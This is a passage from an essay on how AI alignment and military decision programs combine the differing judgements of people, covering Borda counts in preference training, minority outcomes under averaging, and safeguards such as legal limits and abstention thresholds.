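|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Air strike | Ground assault | Blockade |
| 3 | Ground assault | Blockade | Air strike |
| 1 | Blockade | Ground assault | Air strike |

The air strike would beat either of the other plans by six votes to four. But the ground assault gets the most points (13, against 12 for the air strike and 5 for the blockade), so a model trained on these officers' comparisons would recommend the assault. This may be a reasonable compromise, since no officer ranks the assault last and four rank the air strike last, but the designer should know that the recommendation goes against the majority's preference.

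If the blockade became impossible, the air strike would beat the assault by six to four, even though no officer had changed their mind about either option. The officers could also manipulate the result. If two of the six who favour the air strike pretended to prefer the blockade to the assault, the assault would drop to 11 points and the air strike would win.

With only two options, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, and neither rule accounts for how much is at stake for each voter. A villager who might lose a child would have one vote, the same as an officer who slightly prefers a quicker operation. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college. Most of its users are well off and don't want to read about grants for low-income students, so it learns to mention the grants less, which does serious harm to the few who need them. The researchers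 prove that no method using only comparisons can always identify the option with the greatest average benefit.

One remedy is to learn a range of scores for each option instead of one score, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. Researchers tested this on chatbot data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm, without telling the program which were which. In one version, the content of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harm data, but only 53 per cent when the researchers mixed the two. This drop showed that the program had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

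Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the bottom of each answer's range of estimated scores. A standard model scored the unsafe answer higher on 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick it, while the best cautious version did so on 13 per cent and was almost as good at recognising helpful answers. A military version could mark down any plan that some judges found terrible, but it would give extra influence to people with extreme views, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

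### Does averaging override minorities?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging step in the Moral Machine system. They imagined a population of two groups, with no disagreement within either group. Each group's weights form a vector, and the wider the angle between the two vectors, the more often the groups disagree. The system averages the vectors in proportion to the groups' sizes.

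The natural expectation is that a minority of 30 per cent would win 30 per cent of the disputes. Feffer and colleagues show that it wins fewer, and that the shortfall grows as the groups move apart. Their formulas give these results for a 30 per cent minority:

| Angle between the groups | Share of dilemmas in dispute | Disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
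| 150° | 83% | 13% |

These figures apply when people report their views honestly. If the minority exaggerates its views, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction and cancel the effect. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever this leads to a stable outcome in which each group settles on one answer, the majority wins every dispute. Officers have little reason to lie in an anonymous academic survey, but they might lie if they knew their answers would set the weights for a weapon.

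The objection is fair, but averaging treats minorities better than some obvious alternatives. If the same two groups took a majority vote on every dilemma, the minority would never win. Taking the median of each weight would remove an individual's incentive to lie, but the majority would still always win. The only alternative Feffer and colleagues discuss that gives the minority its exact share is to pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but an army could hardly justify a death to the bereaved family by saying that it had picked an aggressive officer at random.

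A proportional share is not obviously the right aim either. If 30 per cent of a panel thought that soldiers could shoot prisoners, they shouldn't win 30 per cent of the disputes about prisoners. Feffer and colleagues worry about disadvantaged groups, but the people endangered by a decision are not always the voters in the minority. Letting a minority of officers win a few more disputes may not protect villagers near a target from being killed.

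Others reply that designers should choose the rule more carefully instead of giving up on combining judgements. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for using social choice theory to decide which people to ask, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, describes how formal conditions on voting rules reveal failures in current training methods and suggest other ways to handle disagreement. The research is also moving beyond rankings of chatbot answers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), for example, takes a social choice approach to collective consent.

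Designers can use this work to learn what each rule does, which is valuable because a standard training method can easily hide a Borda count. They can't use it to determine which rule is morally right. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's opinions only moves the task of weighing moral considerations elsewhere, often in a way that is hard to see. In the case of the ten officers, for example, whoever chose between a majority vote and a Borda count would decide whether the army bombed or attacked on the ground, perhaps without having thought about either plan.

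### Alternatives to a single verdict

Designers can make the voting rule matter less by applying legal limits first. The Moral Machine system uses voters' preferences only if there is no technical way to avoid the crash and the law does not settle what to do. A military program could likewise remove any option that targets civilians before consulting a panel. This would stop a majority from approving such an attack, as a majority did in the experiment on the Taliban site. It would also protect civilians who had no seat on the panel.

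However, a program could use the law to rule out only the clearest violations of proportionality, and would have to leave the contested cases to the vote. Legal limits also would not protect a civilian whom the program mistook for a combatant.

For the cases that remain, a program could report the split to the officer responsible for the decision, for example that 57 per cent of the panel preferred the air strike, that most of the lawyers opposed it, and that its opponents mainly feared escalation. The officer would learn much more from this than from the recommendation "air strike" alone, and might find a plan that met the main objection. This also keeps a person answerable for the choice.

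Showing an officer the panel's judgements doesn't combine them, because the officer decides and the panel only advises. The advice may still carry too much weight, as the experience of the nurses and the cadets suggests. An officer who reads "57 per cent" might treat it as permission. Where there is time, asking officers to record their own judgement before they see the panel's would help. When an autonomous weapon must act within seconds, an officer has no time to consult the panel at all.

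A program can also withhold a verdict when the split is close. Suppose it gives one only if at least 34 of 51 judges, or two-thirds, agree. If the judges are independent and each is right 55 per cent of the time, they will reach that threshold in only about 6 per cent of cases, but the majority will be right in about 98 per cent of those. Under this rule, the program would have given no verdict on nearly all, and perhaps all, of the six war scenarios.

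Shared training also undermines this safeguard, because a large majority is good evidence only if its members could have made different mistakes. The officers whose training misled them in 40 per cent of scenarios would reach a two-thirds majority about 94 per cent of the time, and about 40 per cent of those majorities would be wrong.

If the program abstains, the army also has to decide what to do next. If it holds fire whenever the program gives no verdict, a close split has the same effect as a vote against attacking, and soldiers or civilians on the army's own side may die as a result. If it attacks unless the program's verdict is against it, the same split allows the army to kill. When a delay would do little harm, the army can gather more information or look for another plan. When it can't wait, holding fire seems the better default for an attack that endangers civilians, unless holding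 fire would put more lives at risk.
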